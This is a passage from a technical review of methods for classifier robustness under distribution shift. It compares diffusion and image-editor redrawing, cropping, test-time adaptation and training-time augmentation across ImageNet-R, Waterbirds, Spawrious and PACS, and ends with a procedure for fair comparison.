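Redrawing can cause a new mismatch even if it removes the old one, because the classifier learned from real photographs and now receives generated ones. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, isolated this effect by running DDA's redrawing step on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which had no shift to remove. At DDA's usual noise level, Swin-B's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 61.6%, and ConvNeXt-B's fell from 83.9% to 65.1%.

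Their remedy, synthetic-domain alignment, also adapts the classifier to generated images. They generated 50,000 labelled images with a second diffusion model, passed them through the same noising and denoising as the test images, and fine-tuned the classifier on the results. At test time, they averaged the original classifier's prediction for the original image with the fine-tuned classifier's prediction for the redrawn one. On ImageNet-C, the method scored 32.5% with a ResNet-50 and 51.9% with ConvNeXt-B, 2.8 and 2.5 points more than DDA. The ResNet-50 still scored 31.9% when fine-tuned on only one generated image per class, so the network seems to learn the look of generated images more than anything new about the classes.

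Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs to this mismatch rather than to image quality, since the redrawn pictures look nearly the same to a person. Their results only partly support this explanation. Fine-tuning raised Swin-B's accuracy on redrawn photographs from 61.6% to 67.6%, recovering 6 of the 22 lost points. Much of the remaining loss is probably due to missing or altered details that the classifier needs to tell similar classes apart.

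The method also loses a practical advantage of redrawing, which is that the classifier stays fixed. The classifier instead needs further training whenever someone changes the diffusion model. The published tests cover corruptions and watermarks but not natural shifts.

### Using a general image editor

DDA needs a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own kind of images. Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025), in *Test-Time Modification*, use an off-the-shelf image editor instead, which takes an image and a written instruction. If $G$ is the editor, $x^T$ the test image and $t^S$ a prompt describing the training domain, the prediction is

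$$y=f\big(G(x^T,t^S)\big).$$

The argument for describing the *training* domain is that someone knows what it looks like. Generating extra training images for every domain that might turn up would require a separate description of each, and the list could be endless.

A person writes a request that describes the task, the editor, the kind of scene and the shifts to expect. The request also includes advice from the editor's documentation and the requirement that the layout stay the same. A multimodal language model such as GPT-5 turns it into one shorter prompt, which the editor uses for every test image. For driving scenes, the prompt specifies a sunny day, clear and dry weather, and objects that stay where they are. The person must supply slightly more than a description of the training domain, because they have to anticipate the likely shifts.

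Jadon and colleagues also tested segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. There they average the predictions for the original and edited images:

$$y=\tfrac12 f\big(G(x^T,t^S)\big)+\tfrac12 f(x^T).$$

If an editor moves or deletes a car, the predicted labels at those pixels will be wrong, and averaging in the predictions from the original image helps correct them. On driving scenes in bad weather, a segmentation network scored 60.5% on the original images, 60.6% on the edited ones, and 64.3% when its predictions for the two were averaged. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

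They don't average predictions on the original and edited images for classification, because a single label for the whole image doesn't depend on where things are. Small movements therefore do no harm, but an edit can also change the class, and then the original image could still help. Averaging did help classifiers in DDA. It might help less on ImageNet-R, where the ResNet-50 is so much worse on the originals that giving them equal weight could lower accuracy. It's hard to say which effect would be larger without a direct test.

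| Classifier | ImageNet-R, original images | Edited images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 60.8 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 22.2 |

These gains are several times larger than GDA's, and the best augmentation method in the paper's comparison reached only 46.8%. To save time, Jadon and colleagues ran a compressed version of the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit with few generation steps, and they expect the full version to do better. A ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, so editing closed slightly less than half of the gap.

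The editor and classifier work well together, but the result doesn't show that the ResNet-50 has learned to recognize tattoos and toys. To redraw a cartoon lion as a real lion, the editor has to identify the cartoon as a lion, at least implicitly. It could have learned to do this from web images that include many cartoons. As with CLIP, a high score therefore isn't evidence of generalization to an unseen style.

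### What it costs

The full Qwen editor took 90.5 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre graphics card. FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a smaller editor, took about 2 seconds on the same card and 0.4 seconds on a newer one. At those speeds, editing the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R on a single A100 would take 31 days with Qwen and 17 hours with FLUX.2 Klein 4B.

The small editor's results are encouraging, but they come from segmentation. It scored higher than the large one on night scenes (50.9% to 47.1%) and slightly lower in bad weather (64.0% to 66.4%). Redrawing a sketch as a photograph is a bigger change than brightening a street, so a small editor might do worse on ImageNet-R. Faster editing can also lower accuracy. FLUX.1 Kontext Dev, limited to eight steps, lowered the segmentation score in bad weather from 60.5% to 57.0%.

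Writing the prompt adds almost nothing to the cost, because the language model runs only once.

### How redrawing goes wrong

A model that redraws a test image can add, delete or alter objects. Gao and colleagues found that DDA added details that weren't in the original even when it redrew an undamaged photograph of a peacock. For classification, the worst edit is one that changes the class. If a sketch could show either a wolf or a husky, a photorealistic version has to look like one or the other, and the classifier may then be confident without good reason.

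Jadon and colleagues claim that editing reduces the uncertainty inherent in an image, for instance by clearing away snow or raindrops. In one sense it can't. The edited image depends only on the original, the prompt and random noise, so

$$I\big(Y;G(X)\big)\le I(Y;X),$$

where $I(Y;X)$ is the information that the image $X$ carries about the label $Y$. An editor can make existing evidence easier for the classifier to use, and it can apply its general knowledge of what things look like. It can't find out what was under the snow in that particular picture.

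**Harm to good classifiers.** Suppose a classifier has accuracy $a$ on the original images, and editing spoils a fraction $b$ of its correct predictions and repairs a fraction $r$ of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a(1-b)+(1-a)r.$$

The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 60.8%. If editing the images made 10% of its correct predictions wrong (an invented figure), it must have corrected about 44% of the wrong ones. At the same rates, a classifier that starts at 90% would fall to about 85%, and only classifiers below about 82% would gain. Real rates differ between classifiers, but a more accurate one has more correct predictions to lose. DDA fits this pattern on ImageNet-R, where it helped the ResNet-50 and hurt CLIP.

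A higher average can also hide lower scores for particular classes. In a test of object detection at night, editing the images with FLUX.1 Kontext Max raised one detector's average score from 13.4% to 28.4% but lowered its score for bicycles from 41.1% to 36.3%.

The quality of the edit depends on the prompt. Short instructions such as "remove snow from the image" often failed to produce the intended change. When a language model wrote the prompt without the detailed request, the editor removed a car from the road along with the snow. Jadon and colleagues got a clean result with their full procedure, but someone with a new kind of image has to test their own prompt, and should do so on images from the training domains or another domain that isn't the test domain.

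The same editor gives different results for the same image and prompt, depending on its random starting noise. Segmentation scores on 50 night scenes had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points over ten complete runs. The average over 30,000 ImageNet-R images should vary much less, but an individual image's predicted label can still change between runs.

An evaluator can check for several of these problems with little effort by editing a few hundred labelled photographs that the classifier already gets right, using two or three random seeds, and counting how many it then gets wrong. The classifier got these photographs right before editing, so any new errors come from the edits. The experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how many errors editing can cause even when the edited pictures look fine.

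### Updating the model instead

Test-time adaptation leaves the test images alone and changes the classifier. Its best-known method, Tent, works on the normalization layers found in most image networks. Such a layer takes a feature value $u$ and computes

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Normally, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training images. Tent takes them from the current batch of test images, which compensates for simple changes such as generally darker pictures. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent to lower the average entropy of the predictions,

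$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 one. Lowering it needs no labels, because the update only has to make the prediction more confident. This helps if the classifier already favours the right class, but otherwise it reinforces the mistake. Entropy is also at its minimum of zero when the network gives every image the same label with complete confidence.

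Tent needs large, mixed batches because a mean computed from one image is unreliable, and a batch containing only dogs makes predicting "dog" for every image look like a good solution. Tent's updates accumulate, so early mistakes also affect later batches.

On ImageNet-C, Gao and colleagues tested a version of Tent that also discourages predicting one class too often. With shuffled batches of 64 images, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 37.8%, compared with 29.7% for DDA. Its accuracy fell to 10.4% when the images were sorted by class, and to 11.4% when shuffled images arrived one at a time. DDA treats each image separately, so its accuracy doesn't depend on their order. Camera traps suit Tent poorly, since a burst usually shows the same animal several times.

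### Test-time adaptation on natural shifts

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on corrupted images and on two datasets with natural shifts, Office-Home and a 126-class part of DomainNet. Taking $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the test batch raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.2% to 31.7%. It added only 2.3 points on DomainNet and lowered accuracy on Office-Home from 59.8% to 59.3%. A new style apparently changes more than the mean and spread of each feature.

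The best method for test images that arrive in a stream was T3A, which leaves the network's features unchanged and gradually adjusts its typical example of each class. It gained 4.0 points on Office-Home and 4.6 on DomainNet but did not help on ImageNet-C. Methods that used the whole unlabelled test set over several passes did much better, with the best gaining 9.8 points on Office-Home and 12.5 on DomainNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method did well on every type of shift.

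In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) trained a network on the photographs in PACS and then gave it all the paintings, cartoons and sketches, in that order. The last column shows the network's accuracy on photographs after it had adapted to the other styles.

| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4 | 28.0 | 42.9 | 99.7 |
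| Mean and spread from the test batch | 68.1 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 98.7 |
| Tent, one update | 67.3 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 97.6 |
| Tent, ten updates | 67.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 62.6 |

Minimizing entropy gave worse results than using the test batch's mean and spread alone, and with ten updates the network had largely collapsed by the time it reached the sketches. Using the batch's mean and spread is itself a simple form of test-time adaptation, and it more than doubled accuracy on cartoons. Gui and colleagues, who propose asking a person to label a few hundred test images, therefore go too far in concluding that current test-time adaptation can't solve domain shifts. But the method isn't dependable, since on VLCS it lowered accuracy on the SUN09 photographs from 41.1% to 33.3%.

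In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on three collections of faces gathered and labelled in different ways. Across the nine transfers to a new collection, Tent helped in five and hurt in four, with an average gain of 0.6 points. SHOT, which assigns provisional labels to the test images and retrains the features on them, changed results by anywhere from a gain of 11.3 points to a loss of 14.3.

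The researchers found that Tent tends to help when the new collection has cleaner labels than the old one, and SHOT when it has noisier labels. They also suggest that T3A works best when two collections are least alike. The evidence for that is thin, because between the least similar pair, T3A gained 7.5 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other. Without labels from the new domain, a user would find it hard to choose a method in advance, and the wrong one can be much worse than leaving the classifier alone.

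Adaptation is at least faster than redrawing. In tests by Turnbull and colleagues, Tent and two related methods took about 1.5 to 5 times as long as the unadapted network, and T3A took hardly any extra time. The slowest method took 54 times as long and never improved accuracy on a new collection.

Avoiding gradient updates doesn't remove the need for a stream of images. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, adapt CLIP by storing the features of a few confidently classified test images for each class. They estimate the centre of class $k$ as

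$$\mu_k=\alpha\,\mu_k'+(1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_k,$$

where $\mu_k'$ is the weighted average of the stored features and $\hat\mu_k$ comes from CLIP's text description of the class. The weight $\alpha$ is zero when nothing is stored and grows as confident examples accumulate. For the first image from a new domain, the class centres are therefore still the ones CLIP started with.

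## Comparing changes to the input with changes to training

Few researchers have tested a changed input and a changed training method on the same benchmark. The table shows three such comparisons, all with ResNet-50 classifiers. The ImageNet-R scores come from Jadon and colleagues, and the other two rows from Janouskova and colleagues.

| Test | Ordinary training | Best training method listed | Changed input |
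|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 36.1 | 46.8 (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 60.8 (redrawn images) |
| Spawrious, accuracy | 77.5 | 90.2 (JTT) | 96.4 (crops) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 80.8 | 92.6 (DaC) | 92.1 (crops) |

JTT trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first misclassified. DaC recombines parts of different training images and uses labels in addition to the class labels. MaskTune, the best competing method on Waterbirds that doesn't use such additional labels, scores 86.4%.

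The methods in each row differ in much more than whether they change the input or the training, so the gaps between them may have other causes. At face value, changing the input does much better on ImageNet-R and Spawrious and about as well on Waterbirds, where the half-point gap would amount to three birds if the worst group had 600.

### What the comparisons don't control

Janouskova and colleagues changed both the training and the input of the model that scored highest on Spawrious. They fine-tuned it on crops of the training images, which they made by prompting a detector with "dog". The 96.4% is therefore the score for both changes together, and they give no score for a ResNet-50 trained on full images and tested on crops. They also fine-tuned on crops for Waterbirds.

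For ConvNeXt on the ImageNet test sets, they do report the intermediate step.

| Test set | Full images | Crops, no further training | Crops, after training on crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.9 | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Here most of the gain came from changing the input, and further training made a large difference only on ImageNet-A. The proportions could be quite different on Spawrious, where the background nearly determines the breed in the training images. A network trained on those full images may never learn what the breeds look like well enough to benefit from a good crop.

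The rival methods' scores on Spawrious also come from an earlier paper. Six of them match, to two decimal places, the ResNet-50 results that *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) reported for the easy version of its one-to-one task, in which each breed has one usual background. The dataset has five other versions, most of them harder. On the hard many-to-many version, where pairs of breeds swap pairs of backgrounds, ERM's score falls from 77.5% to 58.7% and CORAL's from 89.7% to 68.0%, so a lead on the easy version may not carry over to the harder ones.

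ERM's score on the easy version varies a lot between studies. Janouskova and colleagues list 77.5% for ERM, but their own ResNet-50, trained and tested on full images, got 80.9%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 93.3%. Crops lead these baselines by 19, 15 and 3 points, respectively.

Model selection probably explains part of this spread. Lynch and colleagues report that every method they tested reached 98–99% on familiar data, so validation accuracy barely separates a network that learned to recognize dogs from one that learned to recognize beaches. Janouskova and colleagues saw large differences between checkpoints. Their ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on full Spawrious images after training on them, and 94.3% with crops.

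On Waterbirds, the crop classifier gained 3.6 points over the researchers' own full-image baseline of 88.5%, much less than its 11.3-point gain over the ERM score they list. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that crops, MaskTune and ERM used a corrected version of the dataset while DaC used the original, so the nearly equal scores for crops and DaC come from different data.

The ImageNet-R comparison is cleaner in that the baseline doesn't favour either side. The rival scores again come from an earlier paper, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), but its plain ResNet-50 scores 36.1%, the same as the one Jadon and colleagues started from.

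Outside data is a bigger problem there. DeepAugment and AugMix alter ImageNet's training photographs, whereas the image editor was trained on a vast collection of web images, probably including many drawings. One competing model, pretrained on about ten times as many ImageNet pictures, scored only 37.2%, so a larger collection alone isn't enough to score well.

If web data is allowed, a classifier trained on it is the obvious alternative to changing the input. The CLIP model that Tsai and colleagues tested gets 72.7% on the original ImageNet-R images, 12 points more than the ResNet-50 gets on redrawn ones. On Spawrious, SigLIP2 scores 95.3% on full images without any training on the task, about one point less than the ResNet-50 trained and tested on crops. Both results weaken, but do not eliminate, the case for changing the input when a web-trained classifier already recognizes the objects.

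### A smaller comparison that includes familiar images

A method that raises accuracy on drawings could lower it on photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports almost no loss from augmentation. On photographs of the same 200 classes, the plain ResNet-50 scores 92.1% and the augmented one 92.0%. Jadon and colleagues don't report the ResNet-50's accuracy on redrawn photographs, so their results don't show whether redrawing lowers it.

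Janouskova and colleagues do include familiar images when they compare their cropping method, RCOR, with deep feature reweighting (DFR). RCOR doesn't change the network, while DFR retrains only its last layer, here on ImageNet photographs and copies repainted in other styles.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| DFR's starting network | 76.0 | 23.8 |
| After DFR | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| RCOR's starting network | 74.6 | 23.5 |
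| With RCOR | 77.5 | 26.6 |
| Newer weights, neither method | 79.3 | 27.8 |

The two methods gain about the same on ImageNet-R, but on ImageNet DFR loses 1.5 points and RCOR gains 2.9. This favours cropping, although some of RCOR's gain may come from combining two predictions. Newer ResNet-50 weights alone beat both methods on both test sets. With those weights, RCOR reaches 81.2% on ImageNet and 30.6% on ImageNet-R.

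These networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so RCOR's 26.6% isn't comparable with the 60.8% for redrawing.

### Using segmentation during training instead

A segmentation tool, which separates objects from backgrounds, can process either the test images or the training images. Roder and Schweighofer chose the training images. They reason that classifying only the object at test time requires a reliable segmentation of every new image and adds computation to every prediction. If training makes the classifier ignore the background, the tool isn't needed after training.

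Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps.

1. A person marks the object in a few hundred training images, using a coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these labels to find the object in every training image.
3. An inpainting network fills the hole where each object was, which produces complete backgrounds.
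4. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each object, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

The method was tested on Waterbirds twice, first with the normal training set and then without the 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match. In the second test, nothing in the training data showed that the background could be misleading. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The model is a ResNet-50 except in the last three rows, where models trained on web data classify the images without training on the task.

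| Method | Normal training set | No mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| GroupDRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| SAM3, zero-shot | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, zero-shot | 70.6 | 70.6 |

GroupDRO and DFR fail when they have no birds on mismatched backgrounds to learn from. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method fills in either the object or the background and trains the classifier to recognize the class only when the object is visible. It uses an exact outline of the object in every training image, which takes far more labelling than AutoBackSwap needs.

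The zero-shot rows show how well large models classify the images directly. SAM3 is a segmentation model that accepts text prompts, and Roder and Schweighofer turned it into a classifier by choosing the class whose mask covered the largest area. SAM3 and CLIP both did badly. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, did better after they told it to ignore the background. So AutoBackSwap's performance on Waterbirds doesn't come just from an outside model that could have classified the images directly.

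Spawrious gives a different picture. The table lists overall accuracy.

| Version | ERM | Chang and colleagues' method | AutoBackSwap | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 93.3 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| One-to-one, medium | 80.8 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| One-to-one, hard | 87.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 93.0 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 80.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 94.0 |
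| Many-to-many, hard | 74.9 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 92.8 |

CLIP matches or beats AutoBackSwap on four of the six versions. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because web data contains many dogs, without a strong link between these breeds and these backgrounds. AutoBackSwap scores 88.9% on the worst group in the easiest version, slightly below ERM's 89.1%.

On a new set of 4,096 generated pictures of vehicles, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 9.5% and AutoBackSwap's was 87.2%. With more exact masks, AutoBackSwap reached 90.1%, so better segmentation would still help.

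On Waterbirds, the masks mattered more than the inpainting. Replacing the inpainted area with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Masks that missed parts of the bird did a lot of harm, while some extra background did little, so it is safer to include doubtful patches when labelling.

Roder and Schweighofer tuned hyperparameters using worst-group accuracy on validation images, and reused the Waterbirds settings for the test without mismatched birds. The tuning therefore still gave the methods some information about mismatched birds, though in the same way for all the trained methods. A larger gap is that no classifier in the study receives segmented or cropped birds at test time. The study's argument about cost is sound, but its experiments can't show which use of segmentation gives better accuracy.

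The crop results from the other study don't settle the comparison either, because the two studies had different full-image baselines. On Waterbirds, AutoBackSwap scored 93.0% against a baseline of 74.9%, and the crop classifier scored 92.1% against a baseline of 88.5%.

### Do the gains add up?

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between changing the input and changing the training, unless the two fix the same errors. To find out, let $a_{00}$ be the accuracy with neither change, $a_{10}$ with only the new training, $a_{01}$ with only the new input, and $a_{11}$ with both. The interaction is

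$$I=a_{11}-a_{10}-a_{01}+a_{00}.$$

If $I$ is zero, the gains add up exactly. If it is negative, they overlap.

In *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, Lin, Wu and Zhang (2025) ran enough combinations to calculate this. Their method makes 100 slightly warped copies of each test image, some by displacing the pixels smoothly and at random, and others by moving the points of a four-by-four grid. The warping is meant to change local texture while keeping the shape recognizable. The fixed classifier labels the original and every copy. The method then discards predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold and averages the rest to choose the class. If no prediction passes the threshold, the method uses the prediction for the original image.

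They added this to classifiers trained with six methods. The table shows how many points of average accuracy it gained in each case.

| Training method | PACS, ResNet-18 | PACS, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, ResNet-18 | Office-Home, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DANN | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| RSC | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| V-REx | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mixup | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
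| CORAL | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These gains are calculated from the four domain scores because some printed averages are wrong. For CORAL with a ResNet-50 on PACS, the paper gives an average of 85.26%, but the four scores average 86.26%. Using the printed average would overstate the gain by one point.

On PACS with a ResNet-18, ERM scores 80.56%. Mixup alone adds 1.30 points, warping alone adds 1.45, and together they add 2.54, so $I$ is about −0.2 and the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. For CORAL, $I$ is about −0.6. On PACS, warping always helps ERM more than it helps the other five methods, which suggests that its benefits partly overlap with theirs. On Office-Home, warping often helps the other methods more, but most of those gains are too small to support a firm conclusion.

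Three quarters of ERM's gain on PACS with a ResNet-18 comes from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.5%. The improvement on sketches is useful, but it is weak evidence that accuracy would improve on new domains in general.

The confidence threshold affects how well the gains combine. In the ResNet-18 tests on PACS, warping without the threshold still adds 1.3 points to ERM, but only 0.1 to 0.5 points to the other methods. With the threshold, warping adds about a point to most of them.

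The tuning may have inflated these results. Lin and colleagues used near-optimal warping strengths and thresholds for each model and dataset. They mention a validation split but also refer to settings from experiments that report accuracy on the test domains. The exact threshold matters little for ERM on PACS, since values from 0.5 to 0.9 all gave accuracies between 81.7% and 82.0%. The warping strength matters more, because too much warping lowers accuracy. The comparison also lacks a control with 100 ordinary crops and flips, so it doesn't show that warping is better than other ways of averaging predictions.

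Other combinations leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance* (2022) reports results for adding test-time adaptation to its own training method, which alone scores 86.6% on PACS. T3A left that score unchanged, and two versions of Tent lowered it to 85.8% and 84.0%. On VLCS, the same versions of Tent lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 71.7% and 74.5%. These methods adapt the classifier, so the results don't apply directly to changing the input, but they show that a gain over plain ERM can disappear when a method is combined with another training method.

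For ImageNet-R, the combination that would answer the question has no score.

| ResNet-50 | Original images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.1 | 60.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8 | Not tested |

The empty cell would be 71.5% if the gains added up exactly, but there's a good argument for a much lower number. The two classifiers do equally well on real photographs, so if redrawing produced perfect photographs, the augmentation would have nothing left to fix and the score would stay near 60.8%. But redrawn images aren't perfect, and DeepAugment trains on pictures that have passed through a distorted image-to-image network, which might make a classifier less sensitive to an editor's artefacts. It's hard to guess which effect is larger. Filling the cell would only require running the augmentation-trained network on images that Jadon and colleagues have already redrawn.

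The nearest published case is *MEMO*, by Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021). MEMO makes randomly altered copies of one test image, takes a single training step that makes the classifier's average prediction over the copies more confident, and then classifies the original. Its tests include ImageNet-R and a ResNet-50 already trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The paper reports gains of 1 to 8 points across its models and test sets, and an improvement over the robust networks alone. This makes it more plausible that redrawing would give some additional gain, but MEMO changes the network's weights and does not turn drawings into photographs.

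### How to run a fair comparison

The following procedure would separate the effect of changing the input from the effects of the other differences. It works for a detector, a segmentation model or an image editor, and "helper" here means any of the three.

1. **Start from one network.** Every method should use the same backbone and the same pretrained weights. The evaluator should rerun ERM and the best rivals with equal tuning budgets instead of copying old scores. On Spawrious, copied ERM scores could change the result by 16 points.

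2. **Declare the outside data and offer it to both sides.** If the input method uses a detector, the training method should be free to crop training images or swap their backgrounds with the same detector. If the input method uses an editor, the training method can use it to redraw training photographs in other styles. Both should work from the same written description of the shifts to expect.

3. **Use the helper as a classifier.** A detector can look for each class by name and choose the one with the highest score. For redrawing, the evaluator can show the test image to the multimodal language model that writes the editing prompt and ask it to name the class. If this beats the full pipeline, the pipeline needs some other justification, such as lower cost. Input methods have a stronger case when the helper can find or redraw an object but can't name its class, as with rare species or machine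 parts.

4. **Fix every setting before the test.** This includes prompts, confidence thresholds, crop margins, warping strength and the rule for combining predictions. The evaluator can choose them on a left-out training domain. Trying several prompts on the test domain and reporting the best is oracle selection, even if the classifier never changes.

5. **Measure ID accuracy with the intervention switched on.** The classifier's published ImageNet accuracy isn't enough, because the method will also redraw or crop ordinary photographs. Without this measurement, nobody can calculate the effective robustness of the whole system.

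6. **Run all four combinations.** These are ordinary training and the new training, each with original and changed images. For crops, the new training could be fine-tuning on crops, which would supply the scores missing from the Spawrious comparison. An evaluator who wants to test background swapping against cropping needs a row for each training method and a column for each kind of input.

7. **Report the cost per image, and the cost of training separately.** The warping method runs the classifier 101 times per image. An image editor can take from under a second to a minute and a half.

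The fifth step can change which method is better in use. Suppose a fraction $s$ of incoming images are drawings and the rest are photographs, and the system redraws all of them. If the ResNet-50 gets $p$% of redrawn photographs right, redrawing beats the augmentation-trained network only if

$$60.8s+p(1-s)>46.8s+92.0(1-s).$$

If $p$ were, hypothetically, 85, more than a third of the images would have to be drawings. A system could avoid some of this loss by redrawing only the images that look unfamiliar, but then the evaluator must also test the rule that selects them.

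The best choice also depends on how many images there are to classify. Suppose a training method takes $C$ seconds of computing once, and an input method adds $c$ seconds for every image. Training takes less total time once there are more than $C/c$ images. Janouskova and colleagues needed about 12 hours on two graphics cards to fine-tune ConvNeXt on ImageNet crops, or 86,400 card-seconds. An editor that takes two seconds per image would use as much time after 43,200 images, ignoring differences between the cards. For a biologist with 2,000 pictures, redrawing them may take less computing time than retraining. A network of camera traps can quickly pass 43,200 pictures, so its owners would have good reason to retrain.
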